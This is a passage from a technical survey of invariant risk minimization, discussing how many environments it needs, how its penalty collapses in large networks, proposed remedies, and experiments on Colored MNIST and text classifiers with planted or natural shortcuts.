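Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduce the number of environments needed from about $d_e$ to the order of $\log d_e$. They keep the Gaussian model but let the environmental features have a different, partly random covariance matrix in each environment. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and processes one group per round. In each round it keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across the group, and discards the rest. A combination that matches by accident in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. The algorithm then fits an ordinary classifier to the features that remain.

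Chen and colleagues prove that the older methods can fail even with the random covariances. With no more than $d_e$ environments, IRM's constraint admits predictors that use only spurious features, and ERM can do worse than guessing when the spurious means reverse. In a simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features and between 3 and 15 environments, feature matching had the highest test accuracy.

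Like all such matching, the algorithm assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. This assumption fails if, for example, the sick patients in one hospital are older than those in another. The algorithm also has to be given the number of invariant features. Chen and colleagues mention another method that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but call it extremely brittle. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the model's assumptions about covariances.

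### Tables with two to ten environments

Hospital and loan tables often have dozens of columns and few environments. Applying the linear Gaussian result to them is an extrapolation, but it suggests that they often have too few environments for IRM. If 40 features change their relation to the label across ten training hospitals, IRM's constraint still allows a representation to keep 31 independent combinations of those features. Ten environments would be enough for at most eight changing features, or nine if the variances are equal.

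The number of environments needed depends on how many independent ways the environments can differ, which may be much smaller than the number of columns. If 20 laboratory values change together because hospitals use different equipment, they may act as a single changing feature, and three hospitals might be enough. But the number of independent differences can't be read from the column names, and it is hard to estimate from only a few hospitals. A new hospital may also differ in a way that none of the training hospitals did.

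Randomly splitting the existing data into more environments adds nothing, because the parts have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relation. Splitting each hospital's records by year is safer if the relation of interest is stable over time, but it leaves fewer records per environment for estimating the penalty.

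The theory predicts that IRM will tie with ERM if the hospitals differ only in which patients they admit, even with enough environments. It also predicts a near tie when there are too few environments, so equal scores are not enough to identify the cause.

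## How the penalty stops working in large networks and at large weights

Even with enough environments, IRMv1 can fail because of how a neural network trains. Kamath and colleagues found non-invariant predictors whose scalar penalty is exactly zero with unlimited data. A network with limited data can also undergo penalty collapse, in which it brings the penalty close to zero by fitting its training labels with very large scores or by shrinking all its scores towards zero.

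An example's margin $m$ is the size of the model's raw score, taken as positive if the score points to the correct label and negative if it doesn't. With logistic loss, scaling up all the scores slightly changes the loss on that example at a rate of $-m\,\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. The scalar penalty for an environment is the square of the average rate over its examples.

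| Margin $m$ | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m\,\sigma(-m)$ | −1.76 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.238 | 0.033 | 0.00045 |

A good model on noisy labels has a low penalty because positive and negative terms cancel. On the original Colored MNIST, the ideal digit-only predictor gives every image a score of about 1.1 or −1.1. The 75% of images it gets right contribute 0.27 each and the other 25% contribute −0.82 each, so the contributions average to about zero.

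A network that has memorised its training labels makes no training errors, so the per-example terms do not cancel, but each is tiny. If every margin is 10, the penalty is 0.0000002 in each environment, whatever features the network uses, compared with 0.057 if every margin is 2. The penalty peaks at a margin of about 1.28 and falls on both sides, so if a network already fits every label, a large penalty weight favours either larger scores or scores near zero.

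### Overfitting with the spurious feature still in use

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that any predictor with zero training loss in every environment solves both full IRM and IRMv1. The loss can't be negative, so no other classifier could do better in any environment, and IRM's constraint holds automatically. Such a predictor also solves REx, because losses that are all zero have zero variance. Logistic loss only approaches zero, but the penalty approaches zero with it. The result doesn't show which of the many zero-loss networks gradient descent will find.

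Lin and colleagues trained ERM networks on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images and recorded an IRM penalty without applying it. (Their caption suggests that it was the variance penalty from REx.) They also measured the share of test predictions that changed when the colour changed. The penalty and this share both rose as the network learned colour. The share then fell somewhat as the network learned the digits, and levelled off at 60% to 70%. The penalty fell to zero as the network memorised the data, and did so sooner in wider networks and with fewer images. When the penalties were applied during training, they still fell to zero while 20% to 40% of the predictions depended on colour.

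Their accuracy figures (in per cent) for the reversed-colour test environment show how much data IRMv1 needs. The oracle is ERM trained on data without the spurious feature.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | REx | Bayesian IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
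| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) had already reported the same pattern in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*. When they halved the usual 25,000 images per environment, IRMv1's test accuracy fell from 66.9% to 58.5%. Its training penalty was close to zero at every sample size they tried.

Network width has a similar effect. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained networks with three hidden layers on 50,000 images and obtained these test accuracies:

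| Units per hidden layer | 64 | 160 | 256 | 390 | 512 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 59.8 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 63.2 | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 73.6 |

Beyond 160 units, IRMv1's training accuracy rose while its test accuracy fell. With 20,000 images, test accuracy fell 27 points between 160 and 640 units. Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to identify an image's colour from the widest IRMv1 model's features, and it was right 89% of the time. The features therefore still contained colour information, though the model's final layer might not have used all of it.

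The penalty sometimes keeps part of its benefit in large networks. Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with over ten million parameters, on ColoredObject, which places cut-out objects on coloured backgrounds. IRMv1 reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for ERM and 85.3% for the oracle. On CifarMnist, which joins a photograph to a digit as the spurious feature, IRMv1 reached 51.3%, ERM 39.5% and the oracle 83.7%.

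Small samples also hurt IRMv1 when the model can't memorise the data. In Lin and colleagues' linear regression with four inputs, IRMv1's squared error rises from 2.15 to 13.75 as the sample shrinks from 5,000 to 500. Four weights can't memorise 500 noisy labels, so the cause there is probably sampling error in the penalty.

The usual precautions against overfitting helped only a little. With 10,000 images and no weight decay (an extra penalty on large network weights), IRMv1 reached 95% accuracy in training and 22% in the test environment. The strongest weight decay gave 50% in both, which is no better than guessing. The best combination of weight decay and early stopping gave 64% in training and 51% in the test environment, so the network had mostly moved from memorising towards guessing.

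### Remedies for overfitting

Lin and colleagues propose Bayesian IRM, which replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers because a distribution is more stable when there is little data. Given the network's features, the method estimates a shared distribution from the pooled data, then estimates one for each environment by taking a single gradient step from the shared distribution on that environment's data. The penalty measures how much better an environment's own classifiers predict its data than the shared ones do.

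With 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM raised test accuracy from 35.6% to 66.4%. Its accuracy was 7 points higher than IRMv1's on ColoredObject and 8 points higher on CifarMnist. Training took 1.5 times as long on the small network and 1.1 times as long on ResNet-18. The theorem about the new penalty assumes unlimited data, so the evidence that it resists overfitting comes from these experiments. Zhou and colleagues report the same mean accuracies on the two ResNet-18 tasks, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Yong Lin and Tong Zhang helped develop Bayesian IRM and also worked on that paper.

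Sparse IRM limits the number of active connections throughout training and learns which ones to keep. The idea is that a small subnetwork has no room for all the spurious and random features, so it needs the invariant ones to reach a low loss. At 640 units it was 13 points more accurate than IRMv1, and the colour-reading test fell to 50%, which is chance level. Sparsity without the penalty reached only 23.5%, so the benefit comes from combining the two. The timing of the pruning also matters. An earlier method that trains the full network before pruning it reached 58.4% on the coloured objects, compared with 72.5% for plain IRMv1 and 87.4% for Sparse IRM.

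Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model, sparse IRM finds the invariant features from a sample whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, claim "the first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of the method, which implies that they consider the original proof faulty. Their analysis gives independent theoretical support for using sparsity but doesn't confirm the accuracy figures.

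Meta-IRM, from Bae and colleagues, takes a trial gradient step on one environment, measures the adjusted network's loss on another, and changes the original weights to lower that loss. Memorising one environment's labels therefore helps little. An additional term keeps these losses similar across environments. With half the usual data, meta-IRM reached 68.3% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for IRMv1. The switch between environments is essential. At the full sample size, measuring the loss on the same environment as the trial step reduced accuracy from 70.4% to 13.6%.

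When a patch in the corner of the image served as a second spurious feature, accuracy fell to 13.4% for IRMv1 and to 54.5% for meta-IRM, the latter barely better than guessing. The test had two training environments and two spurious features, roughly the conditions under which Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theory predicts failure.

The accuracy gains of all three remedies come from their inventors' own experiments. Lin and Zhou say their settings follow the conventions of earlier IRM papers. If those conventions include tuning on the test environment, as they did in 2019, the figures are too high. A newer variant, from *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, extrapolates beyond the training distributions to make the learned features more robust.

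### Shrinkage to the null predictor

A binary classifier that outputs zero for every input gives both classes a probability of one half, so its logistic loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. When Huh and Baidya trained a small convolutional network with IRMv1 at a penalty weight of 10,000, its training and test losses both ended at 0.69. This happened on the original Colored MNIST and on a version with 10% label noise. Applying the penalty only later in training often didn't prevent it.

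| Method | Original: test loss | Original: accuracy, training / test | 10% noise: test loss | 10% noise: accuracy, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 85 / 10 | 0.73 | 94 / 80 |
| IRMv1, squared penalty | 0.69 | 73 / 23 | 0.69 | 60 / 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 64 / 66 | 0.47 | 93 / 91 |
| Oracle | 0.58 | 74 / 74 | 0.24 | 94 / 94 |

The networks in the second row are close to null predictors, with scores near zero, but those scores still follow the colour. Because accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, the networks are right 73% of the time in training and 23% in the test.

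A short calculation shows why a large penalty doesn't remove it. Near zero, let $c$ be the scale of the scores. The loss in environment $e$ then falls by about $ck_e$, where $k_e$ measures how well the chosen feature predicts the label there, and the penalty is about $c^2k_e^2$. With two environments, the best choice of $c$ lowers the IRMv1 objective by

$$\frac{(k_1 + k_2)^2}{4\lambda\,(k_1^2 + k_2^2)}.$$

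$k_1$ and $k_2$ are equal for the digit and in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6 for colour. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the objective falls by 0.000050 with the digit and 0.000049 with colour, so it hardly distinguishes between the two near the null predictor. To move away from the null predictor, the network also has to cross the barrier that makes an initial ERM phase necessary.

Huh and Baidya show the same problem with a linear regression on two features, which has the same four kinds of zero-penalty solution as the two-bit example. From most starting points, gradient descent on IRMv1 didn't reach the invariant predictor.

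The third row of the table uses the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. It keeps the squared penalty but adds each environment's derivative multiplied by a separate number, which it adjusts while the derivative differs from zero. The squared penalty weakens as the derivative approaches zero, so it needs a very large weight to bring the derivative close to zero. The added term doesn't weaken in this way, so Huh and Baidya could use penalty weights of 1 and 10 instead of 10,000.

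This raised test accuracy by more than 40 points on the original dataset and almost 40 on the other. The losses improved less. On the original dataset, the test loss is still 0.69, though the lower training loss of 0.62 shows that the network is no longer null. On the other dataset, the loss is about twice the oracle's, as one would expect if IRMv1 found one of the non-invariant solutions with zero penalty. The gains on Colored MNIST come from this one group. On two-class versions of the natural image collections VLCS and Terra Incognita, the improved IRMv1 was about one point less accurate than ERM.

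Batch size may also matter. Suppose the program splits a minibatch of 256 images from one environment into two halves and multiplies the derivatives from each half. For the ideal digit-only predictor, the product is zero on average, but when weighted by $\lambda = 10{,}000$ it varies between steps with a standard deviation of about 18. With all 25,000 images, the standard deviation would be 0.18. The predictor's total loss over the two environments is 1.12, so on small batches the noise can be much larger than the loss, while at the null predictor the noise disappears.

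In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recommend small batches, which they found worked better than several techniques for large-batch training. Noise can help an optimiser leave a poor minimum, and the best batch size probably depends on the penalty weight. They also warn that a badly chosen test environment can give a false impression of invariance, and recommend testing on a varied set. Bae and colleagues similarly varied the colour error rate from 0.1 to 0.9. As the rate rises, a network that uses colour loses accuracy, while a collapsed one stays near 50%.

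### Conflicting gradients and the length of pre-training

Chen and colleagues describe the difficulty as a conflict between the gradients of the loss and the penalty. A training step that lowers one often raises the other, and they observed this at many penalty weights, for IRMv1 and several other methods. Some conflict is unavoidable because, at any minimum of IRMv1, the gradient of the loss and the weighted gradient of the penalty must sum to zero, so they point in opposite directions unless both are zero.

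Adding the loss and the penalty with a fixed weight $\lambda$ also limits which compromises can be reached. Suppose three networks have a loss and penalty of (1, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 1). None is worse than another on both counts. The middle network has a lower total than the first only if $\lambda$ is above 1.25, and a lower total than the third only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8. No $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so minimising the total never selects the middle network, even if it is the one we want.

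On the version of Colored MNIST with less label noise, Chen and colleagues varied both $\lambda$ and the number of initial ERM epochs (passes through the data), and found that good results required careful tuning of both. The two forms of penalty collapse suggest why. If the penalty starts while the scores are still near zero, they may stay there, and if it starts after the network has memorised the labels, it has little effect. It therefore needs to start after the network has learned the digits but before it has memorised the data. This interval is probably shorter in wider networks and with less data, since the penalty vanished sooner under those conditions in the experiments of Lin and colleagues.

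Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) address this sensitivity in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* by giving the network a diverse set of features before penalised training begins. Chen and colleagues cite this work as an attempt to stabilise results on new environments.

Their method, Pareto IRM, keeps the ERM phase but then recalculates the weights of the loss, the scalar penalty and the REx variance penalty at every step. The user sets only the relative importance of the three terms, which was 1 to $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ in most experiments. On the original Colored MNIST, Pareto IRM reached 69.2%, compared with 67.3% for IRMv1 and 65.8% for both penalties with fixed weights. The gain is small, but a search over fixed weights and pre-training lengths on the less noisy version found nothing better than Pareto IRM.

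They also used WILDS, a collection of datasets whose environments occur naturally. Over six datasets, IRMv1 had the worst average rank of nine methods, at 7.67, while ERM had 4.50 and Pareto IRM had the best, at 2.17. Pareto IRM beat ERM on four of the six. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, accuracy was 29.9% for ERM, 8.2% for IRMv1 and 7.5% for REx. Using both penalties with fixed weights gave 28.7%. These results, too, come from Pareto IRM's inventors. It seems unlikely that combining two harmful penalties would itself remove the harm, so part of the recovery may come from better-chosen weights. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 variant, most of the gain likewise seems to have come from learning the penalty weight.

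### What to log during training

The penalty in the training log can't distinguish an invariant predictor from a collapsed one, but the derivative that it squares often can when computed on held-back data from the training environments. It is best to record this derivative for each environment without squaring it, because its sign shows whether the scores are too extreme (positive) or not extreme enough (negative). The table gives values for the original Colored MNIST, assuming that the memorising network classifies 75% of the held-back images correctly.

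| Predictor | Typical score size | Derivatives, training data | Derivatives, held-back data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 1.1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| ERM with unlimited data | 0.6 to 2.8 | −0.058 and 0.058 | −0.058 and 0.058 |
| Memorised labels | 10 | −0.0005 and −0.0005 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Null | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Derivatives with the same sign suggest that the scores are too large or too small in every environment, which dividing them all by one number can reduce. Opposite signs are more worrying because the model is then overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another. With 5,000 held-back examples per environment, the standard error is about 0.007, so ERM's values of 0.058 are clearly different from zero. With 100 examples, the standard error is about 0.047, so a small hospital with that little data couldn't detect the problem.

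The average size of the scores distinguishes the null predictor from the invariant one. A loss stuck at 0.69 is another warning sign, even if accuracy looks reasonable. Comparing losses between environments isn't enough, because a null predictor would have a loss of 0.69 in all of them. It would therefore pass the test used by Bae and colleagues, who stop training when the standard deviation of the validation losses falls below a threshold.

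Calibration by environment, which Arjovsky and colleagues plotted for Colored MNIST, is a stricter check when done on held-back examples. If examples with predictions near 0.7 are positive 80% of the time in one hospital and 60% in another, the predictor isn't invariant, even if the scalar penalty is zero. To test a feature suspected of being spurious, such as a scanner's code, one can also change its value and count how many predictions change.

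Chen and colleagues tested a rule that selects networks by their penalties as well as their accuracy. Applied to IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, the rule raised accuracy in the worst environment from 9.9% to 24.2% but lowered accuracy in the other two by 5 and 8 points. The selected network was still far worse than guessing when the colours reversed.

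## Text classifiers with planted shortcuts

A linear classifier with a few hundred weights can't memorise tens of thousands of noisy labels, so it largely avoids the overfitting that makes the penalty ineffective in large networks. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues used such a classifier to compare IRMv1 with ERM on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). They added a shortcut, an easily learned spurious feature, to three text collections and reversed its correlation with the label in the test data. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine main settings.

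### Three ways to create a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear layer on top, so ERM and IRMv1 adjusted the same weights. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful (80,000 training texts), which of four topics an AG News article belongs to (101,460), and whether an IMDB plot description comes from a thriller or a romance (70,027).

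In the label-generated design, the label determines a marker word, much as it determined the colour in Colored MNIST. The experimenters inserted "moon" or "sun" into the book reviews before every common function word, such as "the" or "of". The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also corrupted 20% of the training labels so that the text would not dominate.

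In the confounding design, a hidden variable influences both the label and the marker. The hidden variable matches the true class in 75% of the two-class examples. Where they differ, the label takes the hidden variable's value with probability 0.8 (0.5 for IMDB). The marker differs from the hidden variable in 1% of examples in one training environment, 10% in the other and 100% in the test environment. Only this rate changes between environments, so the relation between the text and the label stays the same.

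To create selection bias, the experimenters chose texts so that an existing feature, rather than an inserted word, matched the label in 70% or 90% of the training examples. They tested only on mismatches. For the book reviews, the feature was a positive or negative star rating. For the other two collections it was length, and the typical IMDB training examples were long romances and short thrillers.

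The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Shortcut | Dataset | ERM, in-distribution | IRMv1, in-distribution | ERM, reversed | IRMv1, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated | AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated | IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
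| Confounding | AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRMv1 gains 6.9 to 58.1 points on the reversed data and loses 2.2 to 11.7 points in-distribution. The smallest gain is on IMDB with confounding, where the hidden variable overrides the label less often.

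Few real changes in data reverse a shortcut completely, so testing on complete reversal makes IRMv1's gains look large. But if new data were a mixture of the two kinds in the table, IRMv1 would still do better than ordinary training once the reversed part exceeded roughly 4% to 36% of the data, depending on the setting.

The environments also differ in a way that helps IRMv1. The experimenters knew the shortcut and changed only its strength. This is close to the best case in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theory, where two or three environments are enough if only one feature changes. The classes also have equal proportions in every environment, which matters for IMDB because the genre shapes the text. Suppose a description is three times as likely to come from a thriller as from a romance when the genres are equally common. Its probability of being a thriller is then 75%, but it rises to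 92% in an environment where 80% of the films are thrillers. The best prediction from the same words would differ between environments, so IRM's constraint would count against using them.

### The penalty weight and label noise

Grunenwald and colleagues tried penalty weights of 50, 75, 100 and 125 and chose 100 by accuracy on the reversed data, which is another case of using the test environment for selection. The choice of weight often made little difference, but in one AG News setting accuracy fell from 79.7% at $\lambda = 100$ to 61.2% at 125.

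The paper states that all the IRM variants consistently outperform ERM in this search, but in its own table of search results ERM beats every variant in all twelve confounding entries. ERM's accuracy on AG News is 78% to 88% in those entries but only 24.4% in the main comparison. Each entry averages accuracy over two strengths of the shortcut, so an entry that included the 24.4% result could be at most 62.2%. The search must therefore have used a different confounding design, which the paper doesn't explain. Until someone explains the difference, the three confounding wins are weaker evidence than the other six.

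The same search shows how much the results depend on label noise. These are accuracies on reversed data with the label-generated shortcut, at $\lambda = 100$:

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | ERM | 80.7 | 64.5 | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| AG News | IRMv1 | 73.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Amazon | ERM | 41.2 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Amazon | IRMv1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
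| IMDB | ERM | 51.6 | 35.0 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| IMDB | IRMv1 | 68.5 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

As in Colored MNIST, label noise makes ERM rely more on the spurious feature. With the noise added, IRMv1 does about as well as before on Amazon and better on the other two datasets. This fits Kamath and colleagues' two-bit example, where the scalar penalty removes the spurious feature only if the invariant one is noisy enough, although the text representations here are much larger, at 768 numbers each. Without added noise, ERM beats IRMv1 on AG News by 7 points.

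IRMv1's large gain on IMDB with selection bias probably depends on label noise too. ERM scores 20.9% in the main table, close to the 20.0% it scores in the search with 20% label noise and far from the 54.2% it scores there without noise. In the search, IRMv1 leads by about 16 points on clean labels, compared with its 49-point lead in the main table.

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap in shortcut strength between the training environments while keeping the average strength fixed. With no gap, IRMv1 reduces to ERM, because the best pooled predictor already has zero penalty when the two environments are identical. Even a small gap was often enough for IRMv1 to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

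### Gender in biographies and the names of actors

Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, contains a natural shortcut because some professions have more men and others more women. The classifier isn't given the gender label but can infer gender from names and pronouns. Grunenwald and colleagues paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that 99% had the gender typical of their profession in one training environment and 80% in the other. Every test biography had the gender less common in its profession. The researchers again added label noise, at 25%, and raised $\lambda$ to 1,000.

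Over ten pairs, average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1, and IRMv1 was more accurate on every pair. The average gain was 44 points for the five pairs with similar biographies and 27 points for the five with dissimilar ones, where the text about the work is a stronger cue. IRMv1 still did worse than guessing on attorneys and paralegals, though it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%. In a six-profession task, ERM alone reached 70.6% on the reversed data, so it relied on gender much less there.

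Building these environments requires knowing the gender of each biography's subject. One could also use those gender labels to resample the data until each profession had as many men as women, and then train with ERM. Grunenwald and colleagues compare IRMv1 only with ERM on the skewed data, so they don't show that IRMv1 makes better use of the labels than resampling would.

Their last test used ActorCorr, a dataset from *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) made from IMDB film reviews by using software to find and replace actors' names. In 5% of the training reviews, the replacement was Morgan Freeman, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, usually in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The test set had three versions of each review, one unchanged, one with the matching actor and one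 with the wrong actor.

The table gives the accuracy over all three versions, and the number of points lost when the wrong actor appears.

| Measure | ERM | $\lambda = 10$ | $\lambda = 25$ | $\lambda = 50$ | $\lambda = 75$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 70.4 |
| Loss on negative reviews | 22.1 | 17.9 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
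| Loss on positive reviews | 15.1 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 | −5.1 |

When the test doesn't completely reverse the shortcut, the best IRMv1 model leads ERM by only 0.6 points, less than the spread between runs. But with the wrong actor alone, IRMv1 at $\lambda = 100$ scores 67.1% against ERM's 57.4%.

The average of the two losses falls steadily to 4.9 points at $\lambda = 100$, but this is misleading because the classifier has reversed its response to Sandler. Inserting that name into a positive review now pushes the classifier towards "positive", as inserting Freeman into a negative review still does. The average of the losses' absolute values is smallest at $\lambda = 75$. The best $\lambda$ also depends on how common the names are. When they appeared in 25% of the training reviews, $\lambda = 50$ raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average loss from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

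### Earlier tests with punctuation and identity terms

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, had already adapted the design of Colored MNIST to text. They took sentences from SST-2, a sentiment classification benchmark, and replaced the final punctuation with a full stop or an exclamation mark. The punctuation mismatched the label at the same rates as colour did in Colored MNIST, and the label noise was also 25%. A small neural network classified each sentence from the average of its word vectors.

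ERM reached 30.4% accuracy on the reversed data, IRMv1 reached 61.4%, and an oracle trained without the added marks reached 61.5%. IRMv1 therefore removed nearly all the damage caused by the marks. The 2026 study can't support the same conclusion about its own results because it has no such oracle. The scores are low mainly because of label noise. A model that is right 80% of the time on clean labels drops to 65% when a quarter of them are flipped. Choe and colleagues tried 50 settings, picked the one with the highest worst-case accuracy over three test sets, including the reversed one, and reported results on the same sets. Each set contains only about 290 sentences, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points.

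Choe and colleagues' variants of Colored MNIST also show how much label noise matters. Without it, ERM reached 92.7% and IRMv1 91.0%, even with twenty times the usual number of training steps. IRMv1 did better than chance once the colour's error rates in the two training environments differed by 0.05. It also tolerated some variation in label noise, reaching 70.4% when the noise rates differed by 0.05. At a difference of 0.1, the digit's relation to the label varied as much as the colour's, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Choe and colleagues add in their workshop slides that ERM could work just as well if the training examples are diverse enough.

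A less obvious shortcut gives smaller gains. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) also trained a linear classifier on a frozen language model, to detect toxic comments on news sites. Their shortcut was whether a comment concerned a particular group, which people can express in many ways. It disagreed with the label as often as colour does in Colored MNIST, but they added no label noise.

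On the reversed data, IRMv1 raised accuracy on comments about Black people from 48.2% to 58.1%, on comments about Muslims from 48.6% to 57.0%, and on comments about LGBTQ people from 55.7% to 60.5%. It made no real difference on comments about neurodiverse people (63.0% and 62.5%). Adragna and colleagues estimate that a fully invariant model could reach 80%. They also found that IRMv1 relied on comment length, which was stable across their environments but has little to do with what makes a comment toxic.

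### Removing gender bias from language models

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, trained the whole language model, but with another approach to IRM that has no scalar penalty and so no $\lambda$. Each environment has its own output layer, and the model averages their predictions. Training alternates between environments, and each step updates the shared network and one environment's output layer to reduce the loss on that environment's data. This is a game between the environments, and its equilibrium is meant to be a predictor that is optimal in all of them.

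The gender experiment used two parts of a Wikipedia text collection, one unchanged and the other with its gendered words swapped, so "he" became "she". The model then predicted gendered words hidden in test sentences. The bias score compares the probabilities it gave to the male and female forms, and is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if one form gets all the probability.

When the swapped part was a quarter the size of the unchanged part, DistilBERT scored 0.372 with ordinary training and 0.309 with invariant training. With equal parts, the scores were 0.308 and 0.309. So ordinary training does just as well when the swapped data balance the original data, and the benefit of invariant training is that it needs less swapped text. Considerable bias remains with both methods, since a score of 0.31 corresponds to giving one form about 82% of the pair's probability, and 0.37 to about 84%.

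These scores average over learning rates, training lengths and random seeds, so they don't depend on using the test data to pick a favourable setting. But part of the gain comes from averaging several output layers. For RoBERTa, a larger model, the invariant version scored 0.290 with the unequal parts, and a version that updated all the layers on every batch scored 0.291.

Peyrard and colleagues also trained on 11 kinds of text, such as Wikipedia articles and YouTube subtitles, and tested on others. DistilBERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, fell by 4% on the new kinds of text and by 22% on the training kinds. If the method had mainly removed unstable correlations, perplexity would probably have fallen more on the new kinds.

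## Text, code and molecules with naturally occurring environments

In the tests with planted shortcuts, the experimenters chose a spurious feature and set its strength in each environment. Other datasets have naturally occurring environments, such as reviewers, code repositories or families of molecules. IRM can help on these datasets only if they contain a shortcut whose relation to the label varies across the training environments.

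### Natural language inference in three stages

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, moved from artificial to real data in three stages. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard datasets contain known shortcuts. Negation words in the hypothesis tend to appear with the label "contradiction", so a model can often guess the label without reading the premise (hypothesis bias). Premises and hypotheses that share many words tend to have the label "entailment" (overlap bias).

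In the first stage, the premise and hypothesis were each a single letter, a or b, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. The experimenters flipped 25% of the training labels and added a second letter, c or d, which agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the second letter never agreed with the label, and no labels were flipped. The model was a small neural network.

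In the second stage, they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million real sentence pairs. They put one of three marker tokens in front of each hypothesis. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and they added no label noise.

The third stage used the natural biases in SNLI and in a second dataset, MultiNLI. To measure a bias, Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model that received only the shortcut, for example the hypothesis without its premise. If this model's guess was close to uniform, they called the example unbiased. If it was confident, they called the example aligned when the guess was right and misaligned when it was wrong. They then built two artificial environments, one with aligned and misaligned examples in the ratio 70 to 30 and the other 90 to 10, and added unbiased examples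 to both.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for overlap bias, where the measure is macro F1, which counts both classes equally.

| Stage | Data | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Training data | 85.3 | 75.4 |
| Letters | Added letter always wrong | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Planted markers | Marker right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Planted markers | Marker right 33% of the time | 85.2 | 87.2 |
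| Planted markers | Marker always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Hypothesis bias | Aligned | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Hypothesis bias | Unbiased | 84.5 | 82.6 |
| Hypothesis bias | Misaligned | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Overlap bias | Aligned | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Overlap bias | Unbiased | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Overlap bias | Misaligned | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRMv1's advantage on reversed data falls from 100 points to 4.3 with the planted markers, and to 2.5 and 1.5 with the natural biases. The last two gains are also uncertain, because IRMv1's scores on the misaligned examples have standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.9 points between runs.

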